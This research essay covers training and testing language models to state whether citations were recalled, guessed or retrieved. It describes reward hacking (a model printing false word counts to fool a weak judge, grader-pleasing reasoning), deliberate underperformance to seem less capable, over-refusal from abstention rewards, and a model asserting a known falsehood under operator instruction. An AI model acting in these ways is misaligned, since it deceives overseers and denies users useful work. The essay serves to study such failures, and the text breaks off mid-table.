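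Training has to reward right answers as well as calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. They prevented this by applying the calibration reward only to the part of the output where the model discussed and stated its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%.

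Other designs combine confidence with abstention. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for models that answer from retrieved documents, applies a Brier penalty to answers and bases the reward for abstaining on how reliable the model's other attempts at the question were.

### Rewarding existence doesn't teach origin

All of these rewards depend on whether the answer is right. For citations, that would normally mean checking that the cited work exists, and perhaps that it supports the claim. Such a reward teaches a model to estimate whether a work exists rather than to report whether it remembered the work.

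*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives an example of a model answering correctly without recall. A model that hasn't stored where the band Oasis played their first show could still reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and that the club hosted new bands. It would correctly answer "the Boardwalk" and receive the same correctness reward as a model that remembered the show.

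The labelled citations from the earlier worked example show where the two goals conflict.

| Citation | Origin | Existence reward pushes stated confidence | Origin reward would push a claim of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A landmark paper | Recalled | Up | Up |
| **B.** An invented paper with a plausible title | Inferred | Down | Down |
| **C.** A real paper published after the training data ended | Inferred | Up | Down |
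| **D.** An invented paper copied into many reference lists | Recalled | Down | Up |

Changing how the model words its admission doesn't remove the conflict. A developer could treat "I'm reconstructing this" as an abstention under the threshold rule, and the model would learn to add the phrase when its confidence is below t. The phrase would then indicate low confidence in the citation rather than where it came from. A model with a faint but real memory of a paper would call the citation a reconstruction, and a model that guessed a highly predictable title would present it without comment. The phrase would help a reader decide whether to look the paper up, but it would often be false as a claim about the citation's source.

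### Confessions

OpenAI has trained a model to report on its own conduct, which is closer to reporting where a citation came from. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its answer when a system message asks for one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

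A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and the rewards for the confession and the answer never affect each other. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the points it got by cheating and get more for admitting it. The separation resembles Damani and colleagues' fix, in which the calibration reward applied only to the model's statement about its confidence.

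OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke bad behavior, including scheming, cheating, ignoring instructions and hallucinating. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This average covers all the kinds of misbehavior, so the rate for invented facts could be quite different. Going by OpenAI's wording, the figure is a share of all responses, including those where the model did nothing wrong. That means the model failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

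Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that when the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed, instead of saying it was unsure. The results went the other way in one test. When the model had deliberately given wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable, the trained model often admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

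One experiment used the same weak judge to score the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was poor at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the true length, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

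Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average for the task. But if a lie in the confession also has a 50% chance of working, and the judge can verify an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession. The model can make the admission easy to verify by showing how it cheated.

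This argument is weaker for invented references. A judge can count the words in a sentence once the confession points to it, but nothing in the text of a reference shows whether the model remembered it. OpenAI presents it as an advantage that the judge needs no labels of what really happened. But without labels, a judge could reward a statement about where a reference came from only for being plausible, and a model can easily write "I recall this from a well-known journal" about a reference it invented.

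The failures that OpenAI found matter even more for citations. When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or not realized that it had made a mistake. An invented citation may also be a mistake that the model doesn't notice. A reward for honesty can only bring out information that the model has but leaves out, so it won't help if nothing marks an inferred reference as a guess.

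Barak and colleagues point out that a confession comes from the same weights as the answer and can draw on the activations behind it, including reasoning that the model never wrote down. This might give the confession an advantage over an outside observer. They have not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. That would be the most useful result for anyone hoping to train models to say where their citations came from.

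### A reward for reporting origin

A developer could combine the separate channel used for confessions with the origin labels described earlier. This is a proposal, and no known study has trained a model this way. After writing each citation, the model would state the probability r that it recalled the reference. The developer would score only that statement:

reward for the claim = −(r − o)²

Here o is 1 if the label is "recalled" and 0 if it is "inferred". The model would earn a separate reward if the citation is real and supports the text. Retrieved citations would need no estimate, since they are easy to label. *ATTRICITE* (2026) addresses a different problem, rewarding models for choosing the right search result.

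The two rewards should stay separate. If the reward for the claim also influenced the choice of citation, the model could invent every reference, label them all "inferred" and never lose a point. This would be the same collapse that Damani and colleagues saw when they rewarded calibration alone.

The developer would also need labels throughout training, because the model keeps producing new citations and may gain or lose the ability to recall old ones. Planted references would make labeling easier. If a citation's label is unresolved, the model should receive no reward or penalty for its claim about where the citation came from.

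The training set would need many citations like C and D, where the model guessed a real work or remembered an invented one. If remembered works are real and guessed works are not in 95% of examples, a model that only reports whether the work exists will be right 95% of the time, and training will do little to teach it anything else. The developer could create cases like C by leaving real papers with predictable titles out of the training data, and cases like D by planting invented works in it.

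Finally, the model's activations would have to contain a signal that separates recall from inference, and the model would have to learn to use it. Probes haven't yet shown such a signal clearly, but there is some evidence that a model could learn to use one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned a decision task and were then asked how they made their decisions. The faithfulness of their reports rose to 0.83 during training, well after they had learned the task, although the researchers never trained them to report on themselves. The task didn't involve citations, but the result suggests that a model can sometimes learn to describe what it does without copying labels. If so, training on origin labels might strengthen an ability that has already begun to develop.

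### Training on the model's own answers

Origin labels are expensive, so a developer could instead use a probe to remove doubtful statements from the training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this with ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward. The researchers asked three 7-billion-weight models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, with ten attempts at each. They split the text into single claims, removed some of them, and had a language model join the rest into new training examples. If no claims were left, the example became a refusal.

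Researchers compared two filters: one kept claims that a Wikipedia text supported, and the other kept claims that a probe on the model's hidden states classified as true. They also trained models on the Wikipedia text itself, and used the same number of claims per example in every version.

| Training examples for Mistral 7B | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
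| **None** | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| **Wikipedia text** | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| **Wikipedia text, filtered by probe** | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| **Own text, random claims kept** | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| **Own text, filtered with Wikipedia** | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| **Own text, filtered by probe** | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

*Results on biographies of people not used in training (The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning).*

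The model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the best result even though it contained more errors than the text filtered with Wikipedia. The researchers think that training on true but unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make claims about subjects it knows little about, while familiar material encourages it to write only what it has already learned. Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. A Mistral model trained on plot summaries reached 68.6% on biographies.

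Training cut the number of supported claims per biography by more than half. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 19 before training and 8 after it, not counting the refusals. Even keeping claims at random raised the supported share to 53.4%, so writing less accounts for part of the gain.

A developer could have a model write thousands of references, keep those that a probe accepts, and train the model on them. This would probably reduce invented references, but it would teach the model to leave out doubtful references, not to say how it produced the rest. It would also preserve the probe's mistakes, such as any fake papers by well-known authors that it accepts.

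### How these rewards go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the model refuses too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can push a model into abstaining on every question. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all of them get the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce and the model keeps abstaining. A developer can detect excessive caution by checking whether the model now declines to give references that it gave correctly before training. Adjusting the reward for abstaining gives some control over this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without greatly harming performance, especially in larger models.

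A model could also avoid penalties by citing only famous works. With t = 0.5, a landmark paper that the model has a 98% chance of citing correctly is worth 0.96 points on average, while a more relevant but obscure paper at 60% is worth 0.2. Unless the reward also depends on whether the cited work supports the claim, the model would earn more by citing the landmark even when it doesn't fit. Researchers have not measured this effect for citations, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model might similarly learn to decline to write biographies of people from groups it knows less about. If the effect occurred in citations, the works cited would typically have higher citation counts, and a smaller share of them would support the text.

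Hedging everything is harder to notice, because it can look like good calibration. If half of a model's citations are right, it can state 50% confidence every time and have a calibration error of zero. Damani and colleagues' version with a calibration reward on the confidence statement alone came close to this. Its calibration error was only 0.08, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. The combined reward reached 0.69. Developers should therefore report AUROC as well as calibration error. They should also avoid rewards that give a hedged citation full credit when it is right and no penalty when it is wrong, since the model would then gain by always hedging.

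The checker's mistakes cause a different problem. With t = 0.9 and CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of 5.2%, a model that recalls references perfectly would earn 0.948 − 0.052 × 9 = 0.48 points per citation on average, about half of what it deserves. With RefChecker, which flagged about half of the real references in its test, the same model would lose about 4 points per citation and learn never to cite. To keep correct citations worthwhile, t must be lower than the share of real references that the checker accepts. That share is probably lower for obscure works, because indexes often miss them, so a faulty checker would also push the model toward citing famous ones.

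A model may also learn to win high marks from the judge instead of improving its citations. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They found reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes, yet the model did as well on many of their standard behavior tests as it had before training, so routine evaluation may miss the problem. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the problem showed up as a growing gap between two graders. The weak judge used in training gave the answers higher marks over time, while a stronger evaluator gave them lower ones. A developer can look for the same gap by having people check a random sample of citations throughout training without seeing the automatic judge's scores.

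## Giving the model documents to cite

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by letting the model look up sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a library or the web and puts the results in the model's context for it to cite. The reference then comes from a record instead of the model's weights, so nobody has to work out whether the model recalled or guessed it.

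Retrieval makes it easy to guarantee that a cited work exists. Each search result has an identifier, and the model cites that identifier instead of writing out authors and a title. A program looks up the identifier in the search results and prints the reference from the matching record, or rejects the citation if there is no match. A nonexistent work can get through only if the search engine lists it, as Google Scholar sometimes does.

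This guarantee doesn't cover what the document says, or whether the model used it.

### Wrong documents and late citations

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the standard adult dose of a drug. Document 1 gives it as 100 mg a day, while document 2 mentions 10 mg. The model answers "100 mg" and cites document 2. The answer is right and document 2 is real, but a reader who opens it finds a different dose.

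Such errors were common in their experiment. Two Llama models wrote reports from 15 documents at a time, and a larger model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. The document did not support the sentence in 93 of the 301 citations (31%) by the model with 3 billion weights and in 107 of the 572 (19%) by the model with 8 billion.

Commercial tools have the same problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses. They counted a response as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support its statement, so the range doesn't measure how often the tools invented cases. They classed refusals, and correct answers without a supporting citation, as "incomplete" instead.

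A model can also answer from memory and cite a document afterwards. Suppose it learned the 100 mg dose in training, writes it without using the documents, and then cites document 1 because the dose matches. The citation passes both an existence check and a support check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model arrived at it.

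Whether the model took the dose from document 1 or from memory matters when the documents change, though a reader who only wants evidence for the dose may not care. If a new edition of document 1 lowers the dose to 80 mg, a model that relies on memory may still write "100 mg" and cite the new edition. If that answer is labeled only "retrieved", the reader can't tell that the model retrieved the citation but remembered the claim.

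### Scoring the citations in one answer

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to search the web and scientific papers and then write a long report. The model wraps each claim in a tag that lists the identifiers of the text snippets supporting it. Part of the training reward scores these citations.

A program first splits the answer into claims, and a judge model gives each cited claim two scores. Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Recall is then 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and precision is 1 either way. The program combines the scores as follows:

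claim score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that resolve

The claim score is 0 if recall and precision are both 0. An identifier resolves if it belongs to a snippet that a search actually returned. Here is how the reward would work for an invented answer with five claims:

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
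|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult dose is 100 mg a day | Snippet A, which gives that dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The drug is safe for people with kidney disease | Snippet B, which covers only mild kidney disease | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fewer than 1% of patients have side effects | X, an identifier that no search returned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most patients improve within two weeks | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
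| Dosage is only one part of treatment | None, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average claim score is 2.67 ÷ 5 = 0.53, and two of the three identifiers resolve. The reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.59.

If the model drops identifier X but keeps the claim about side effects, the reward rises to 0.72, because both remaining identifiers resolve. If it deletes that claim and the one about improvement, the reward rises to 0.93. On its own, this reward encourages the model to say less. DR Tulu's main reward counteracts this by scoring the report against a list of criteria, many of which concern what the report should cover. A language model updates these criteria during training, so they can also penalize new tricks, such as copying snippets word for word to raise citation precision.

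Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapt this citation reward for another 8-billion-weight model. They keep the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replace the share of identifiers that resolve with a fuller score:

format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of identifiers that resolve, and m is the share of cited claims that are longer than a few words or symbols. The term d measures how well the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1. With m = 1 and d = 0.5, the example answer's format score and total citation reward are both 0.54.

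The term n rewards citing more sources. An answer that needs only one source, and cites it perfectly, can score no more than 0.93. This encourages a model to add sources that the answer doesn't need, though the effect on training is probably small because citations make up a fifth of DeepRubric's total reward.

The judge's instructions are also lenient. In the version Zhu and colleagues use, a claim counts as partly supported even if a small part of it contradicts the snippet. A long sentence with one wrong dose could therefore get a claim score of 0.67, which is far too high for medical advice.

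DR Tulu's citations improved during reinforcement learning. On a test of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall, although the comparison is rough because Deep Research cites whole web pages instead of snippets.

It is less clear that the citation reward caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 training steps of their main run. In a separate comparison, they continued training from that point to step 1,300 with and without it. The average test score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without, and they conclude that the content criteria account for most of the gains. But because both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, the result shows only that the model could do without it after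 that. The model might not have learned to cite well if it had never had the reward.

Neither reward depends on where the model got a claim. A model that writes the dose from memory and then cites snippet A gets the same perfect claim score as one that took the dose from the snippet.

### Quotation, compression and inference

A citation is easier to check if the model also states how it used the source. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and to label the relation as quotation, compression or inference. If a document gives the adult dose as 100 mg a day, repeating that sentence is quotation, shortening it is compression, and writing that an adult takes 700 mg a week is inference.

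To build the training data, GPT-4o generated labels for existing answers, and human annotators corrected or removed the bad ones. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to imitate 12,540 of these answers, then trained on another 5,256 with two rewards, one for similarity to the reference answer and one for matching its labels. A label counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the relation all match.

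GenProve reached an F1 score of 51.2%, compared with 44.6% for the best of 14 other models. Its score was 92.4% when only the document had to match, so it can usually find the right document but often misses the exact sentence or the relation. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 score only slightly, from 50.5% after imitation alone, but it raised a judge model's average rating of the answers from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5.

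| Relation to the source | GenProve | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quotation** | 65.3% | 57.9% | 27.4% |
| **Compression** | 25.8% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| **Inference** | 29.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

*F1 scores by relation (Wei and colleagues).*

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that models are much worse at labelling sentences that rework a source than sentences that copy one. The results support less well their narrower claim that inference is the main weakness, because their own model did slightly worse on compression than on inference, as did seven of the other 14 models. Some of the errors may also come from the categories themselves, because a loose summary is hard to distinguish from a simple inference.

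These labels describe how a sentence relates to a document, not how the model produced it, so a sentence can match a document's wording even if the model wrote it from memory. The scheme also has no label for a sentence that came from elsewhere. Wei and colleagues left out the "other" category of an earlier scheme because it was rare and vague. A model trained on this data learns to name a source for every sentence, which could encourage it to cite documents for things it remembered.

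### Training a small model to find the paper

Citing from search results works only if the search finds the right document. *ATTRICITE* describes a model with 4 billion weights that was trained to find it. The model receives a passage from a computer-science paper with one citation removed. It has five actions to search, inspect papers and choose one, using the search environment built for CiteGuard. The reward is 1 if it picks the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise.

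Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from papers published the following year. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The gain carried over to biomedical passages, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. But the much larger Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% on the computer-science passages without this training.

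Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test includes a passage only if the missing paper appears in the top 20 results for at least one simple query made from the passage's own words.

The model can't invent a paper this way, but it can pick an unsuitable one, because it is rewarded for picking the paper the author cited, whether or not that paper supports the sentence. The task also trains the model to cite after the fact, since the model is given a finished sentence and has to find a source for it. That is reasonable when a person wrote the sentence, but an assistant that does this for its own sentences should tell the reader that it found the source afterwards.

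### Why removing a document doesn't settle the question

Context-attribution methods test whether a model used a document by removing parts of the context and scoring each part by how much its removal changes the probability of the answer. A low score is ambiguous. If removing document 1 barely changes the probability of the answer "100 mg", the document may be irrelevant, or the model may be able to give the dose without it.

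In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four such methods, including one that uses hidden states instead of the answer's probability. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers used each method's scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

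That figure is hard to interpret because the test's labels record whether the fine-tuning data contained a passage, not whether the model relied on memory when it answered. All six passages were also in the context, so the model could have read a familiar passage there instead of recalling it. A perfect measure of what the model used might therefore disagree with the labels.

Trinh and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores therefore depend on what the model has learned as well as on the content of the passages.

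Methods that read the model's internal states have done better. The probe by Brink and colleagues and the cache experiment by Afendulev and colleagues separated context from memory well, though mainly for short answers with one clear source.

### FACTUM and its replication

Dassen and colleagues applied a similar idea to long reports. At the token where the model writes a citation number, FACTUM measures:

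- how closely the model's state matches the parts of the documents it is attending to;
- how much attention goes to the first token of the text, which may help the model combine information;
- how strongly the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, change the activations;
- whether that change points in the same direction as the change made by attention.

A classifier using all four measures separated unsupported citations from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.715 for the smaller Llama model and 0.737 for the larger. For the larger model, it flagged 69% of the unsupported citations, but two-thirds of the citations it flagged were supported.

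The feed-forward layers were more active for correct citations than for wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model using its stored knowledge to confirm what it read. If they are right, a strong contribution from memory does not indicate a bad citation. This would also mean that FACTUM can't identify citations attached after the fact, because its labels record only whether the document supports the sentence. In the smaller model, attention and the feed-forward layers agreed more for correct citations than for wrong ones, but in the larger model they agreed less.

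Semmar and Sanjuan's replication, *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, casts doubt on the method. They describe the original trends as largely reproducible on the same two Llama models, but report AUROCs of only 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger. Two Ministral models scored 0.50 and 0.48. On the larger Llama, a simple measure of the model's own uncertainty did better, at 0.61.

The replication also has weaknesses. Semmar and Sanjuan used a modified implementation and had to reconstruct some of Ministral's internal values by hand. Their tables also give almost identical comparison scores for three different models, which looks like a copying error. FACTUM's signal may be real, but a developer shouldn't rely on it until someone reproduces the original scores.

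### A labelling rule for mixed answers

Many useful answers combine retrieved documents with what the model already knows. A program could sensibly label whatever it can verify and keep the model's own account separate. The version below is an untested proposal.

The model marks each claim with either a snippet identifier or the words "from memory". The program looks for the identifier in its log of searches, and a judge model compares the snippet with the claim. The program then chooses the label:

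| What the program finds | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The snippet was in the context before the model wrote the claim, and it supports the claim | The reference, with "Retrieved: this document supports the statement" |
| The model searched after writing the claim, and the snippet supports it | The reference, with "Source found afterwards" |
| The snippet doesn't support the claim | No reference, and "No supporting source found" |
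| No search returned the identifier | No reference, and "Not looked up" |
| The model marked the claim "from memory" | "From memory, not looked up", with any reference the model offers marked as unchecked |

The first label means only that the document supports the statement, because the program has evidence for that. The statement may have come from somewhere else.

The log doesn't show whether the model wrote a claim from memory when a suitable document was already in its context. A developer can test for this by changing the document instead of removing it. Suppose document 1 gives a dose of 100 mg and the developer changes it to 80 mg. If the model then answers 80 mg, it is using the document, and if it still answers 100 mg, it is probably relying on memory. Testing every claim this way would take many extra model runs, and a model that took the original dose from the document might still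 reject the altered one because it looks wrong.

Training could also undermine the labels. Under DR Tulu's citation reward, a factual claim honestly marked "from memory" would score 0, the same as a claim with an irrelevant citation. A claim that cites a loosely related snippet which partly supports it would score 0.67. A model trained this way would learn to attach documents to claims it remembers. The developer could give honest memory labels some credit, say 0.3, but if the credit were too high, the model might stop searching.

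Some sentences need two labels. In "The dose is 100 mg, half of what doctors once prescribed", the first part could come from a document and the second from memory. The program would have to split the sentence into separate claims, because a judge given the whole sentence may rate it partly supported and accept the citation.

Readers may also take "Retrieved" to mean "true". Dassen and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when the answers had more citations, even if the sources didn't support the claims. A document can support a statement and still be wrong, and the program would give that document the same label as a reliable one.

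## Testing whether the finished model's labels can be trusted

Before anyone relies on a model that labels its citations as retrieved, recalled or inferred, the developer needs to know how often the labels are correct. The acceptance test proposed here combines methods from earlier research. The developer decides in advance which results would be good enough, collects citations of known origin, and compares each citation's origin with the model's label.

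Outsiders testing a commercial assistant can check its "retrieved" labels and whether the cited works exist. But they usually have neither planted references nor a searchable training corpus, so they can't check whether a citation marked "recalled" was a guess.

### Scoring 200 citations

Suppose a model answers 100 requests and gives 200 citations.

| True origin | Work exists? | Marked retrieved | Marked recalled | Marked inferred | Total |
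|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | Yes | 57 | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| **Recalled** | Yes | 2 | 50 | 8 | 60 |
| **Recalled** | No | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Inferred** | Yes | 0 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| **Inferred** | No | 1 | 10 | 39 | 50 |
| **Total** | | 60 | 80 | 60 | 200 |

*Figures made up for illustration.*

The model labels 162 of the 200 citations correctly, or 81%. This average hides large differences between the labels. Suppose the model also states how likely each label is to be right:

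| Label | Citations | Label is right | Average stated confidence | Works that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | 60 | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| **Recalled** | 80 | 67.5% | 75% | 14 |
| **Inferred** | 60 | 85% | 70% | 40 |

The developer should measure calibration separately for each label, because the overall average can hide errors in opposite directions. The model is overconfident when it marks a citation "recalled" and underconfident when it marks one "inferred". These errors nearly cancel over all 200 citations, where the average stated confidence is 79.5%, close to the true 81%. With more data, the developer should also compare high-confidence and low-confidence claims within each label.

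The most harmful error is marking an invented citation "recalled", because it gives the reader a reason to trust a work that doesn't exist. The model does this with 10 of its 50 invented citations, or 20%. Readers see only the labels, so the developer should also report that 10 of the 80 citations marked "recalled" (12.5%) are invented.

Another four citations marked "recalled" lead to no real work, but their labels are true because the model did remember them. *GhostCite* describes a false reference that a model might well remember. The reference gives the wrong title for the machine-learning paper AugMix, yet it appears in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations of it.

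Two hundred citations are too few to measure precisely how often the model makes its most serious error, labeling an invented citation as remembered. If 50 of them are invented and the model mislabels 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 11% to 33%. To show that the true rate is below 2%, the developer would need about 150 invented citations with no errors. The number needed is actually higher, because citations from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

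### How to look honest by citing almost nothing

The developer also has to count the useful citations, meaning those that lead to a real work, give its details correctly and support the claim. People should check at least a sample of the model's citations, because automatic checkers reject many real references.

Suppose further training makes the model so cautious that it answers the same 100 requests with only 20 citations, all to landmark papers. Suppose also that a third model cites as freely as the original but labels every citation "inferred".

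| Measure | Original model | Very cautious model | Model that marks everything "inferred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Citations given** | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| **Labels that are right** | 81% | 100% | 37.5% |
| **Invented citations marked "recalled"** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Useful citations** | 110 | 18 | 110 |

The cautious model has perfect labels, but it has lost 92 of the 110 useful citations. The third model also avoids the most serious error, but its labels give the reader no information. A developer who reports only that error could make either model look better than the original.

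OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* provides this kind of combined measure for the GPT-5 generation of models, listing the number of correct claims per response next to the error rates. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, while correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the lower error rate can't come mainly from making fewer claims. From GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model, incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6% and correct claims per response from 6.8 to 5.9, so readers lost more information with that improvement.

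### Conditions to vary

A single set of requests can miss the situations where labels fail. The developer should start with ordinary requests and change one condition at a time, since testing every combination would take too many citations.

The test should include obscure and recent works as well as famous ones, because a model that marks everything "recalled" would score well on a test made up mostly of landmark papers. In *GhostCite*, the papers that models cited most consistently across runs were well known, such as U-Net in computer vision. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025, so recent works are a good source of guesses to test.

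Some test requests should concern works or findings that don't exist, so that the right response is to give no citation. The developer should count how often the model cites something anyway, and how often it wrongly declines an answerable request. Other test requests can refer to a missing document. If a user asks about an attached paper and there is no attachment, any citation to it marked "retrieved" is plainly false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders and another 500 that require tools the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of one set.

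Asking for sources can greatly increase the number of invented ones, so the developer should compare neutral requests with demands for a fixed number of references. An operator's instructions can also lead a model to misreport what it knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, it would write that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it recognized the claim as false but treated the request as low-harm. A citation test could include an instruction such as "Users prefer sources you remember" and check whether the model then labels more sources "recalled".

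The developer should test the model on whole fields left out of label training, because the model may learn only how labels should look in the fields it was trained on. Error rates also vary widely between fields. In *GhostCite*, 21.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's references were invalid overall, but 97.2% were invalid in digital libraries. DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate, but its rates ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category.

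**Long conversations.** Models in the experiment by Ranjan and colleagues often lost track of who had supplied a word. The developer should ask for a reference's label immediately and again after a long drafting session in which the user supplies some of the references.

**Retrieval switched off or broken.** A model that usually has a search tool may keep writing "retrieved" when the tool is missing. A tool that returns an error or an empty page makes a harder test, because the model has searched but received nothing to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool among its checks for whether the model deceives users.

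The requests should also look like ordinary use. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, using a tool that reads the model's internal states and a judge model that scored each transcript. The judge model flagged 43% of audit transcripts as cases where Mythos treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behavior. The developer can measure the effect on labels by making the same requests in an obvious exam and in a realistic writing task.

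### Self-knowledge or guessing by fame?

To find out how far a model could get by judging from fame alone, the developer needs a baseline that uses only citation counts.

The retrieved citations are irrelevant here, which leaves 140 of the 200. The model labelled 105 of them correctly (75%). Suppose 48 of the 60 real works it recalled have high citation counts, and so do 6 of the 25 real works it guessed. A program that marks highly cited works "recalled" and all others "inferred" would correctly label 67 of the real works (48 recalled and 19 guessed). It would also label all 50 invented works correctly, because they have no citations, but would mislabel the 5 false references that the model remembered. Its total would be 117 of 140, or 84%.

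The simple program beats the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because a citation count also reveals that a work exists, but even on the 85 real works alone, the program gets 67 right and the model gets 62.

A better comparison holds fame constant. Suppose that, among the 31 less-cited real works, the model marked as "recalled" 7 of the 12 it recalled and 9 of the 19 it guessed. Those shares, 58% and 47%, are too close in such a small sample to show that the model can tell which works it recalled. The developer should choose equal numbers of recalled and guessed works at each level of fame, so that labels based on citation counts alone would be right half the time. Where suitable examples are scarce, the developer can add references to the training data or leave papers out of it.

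Other clues, such as a predictable title or a recent date, could still give the answer away. To control for these, the developer can train a second model on the same labelled examples, show it the same conversations and have it predict whether the first model remembered or invented each citation. This repeats the test for privileged access, which works best when the two models are very similar. If the second model gets 104 of the 140 right and the first gets 105, there is no evidence that the first model has special information about itself.

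Labels that fail these controls can still help a reader decide what to check, but the developer should present them as warnings about reliability.

The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these controls. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. So a statement in the reasoning such as "I remember this paper" needs the same testing as the label.

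### Where current models stand

*GhostCite* reports the broadest of these citation results. Its team asked 13 models for batches of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 computer-science fields, and extracted 331,809 references from the answers. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title at least 90% similar to its own in the bibliographic databases or on the web.

| Model | Invalid references |
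|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 14.2% |
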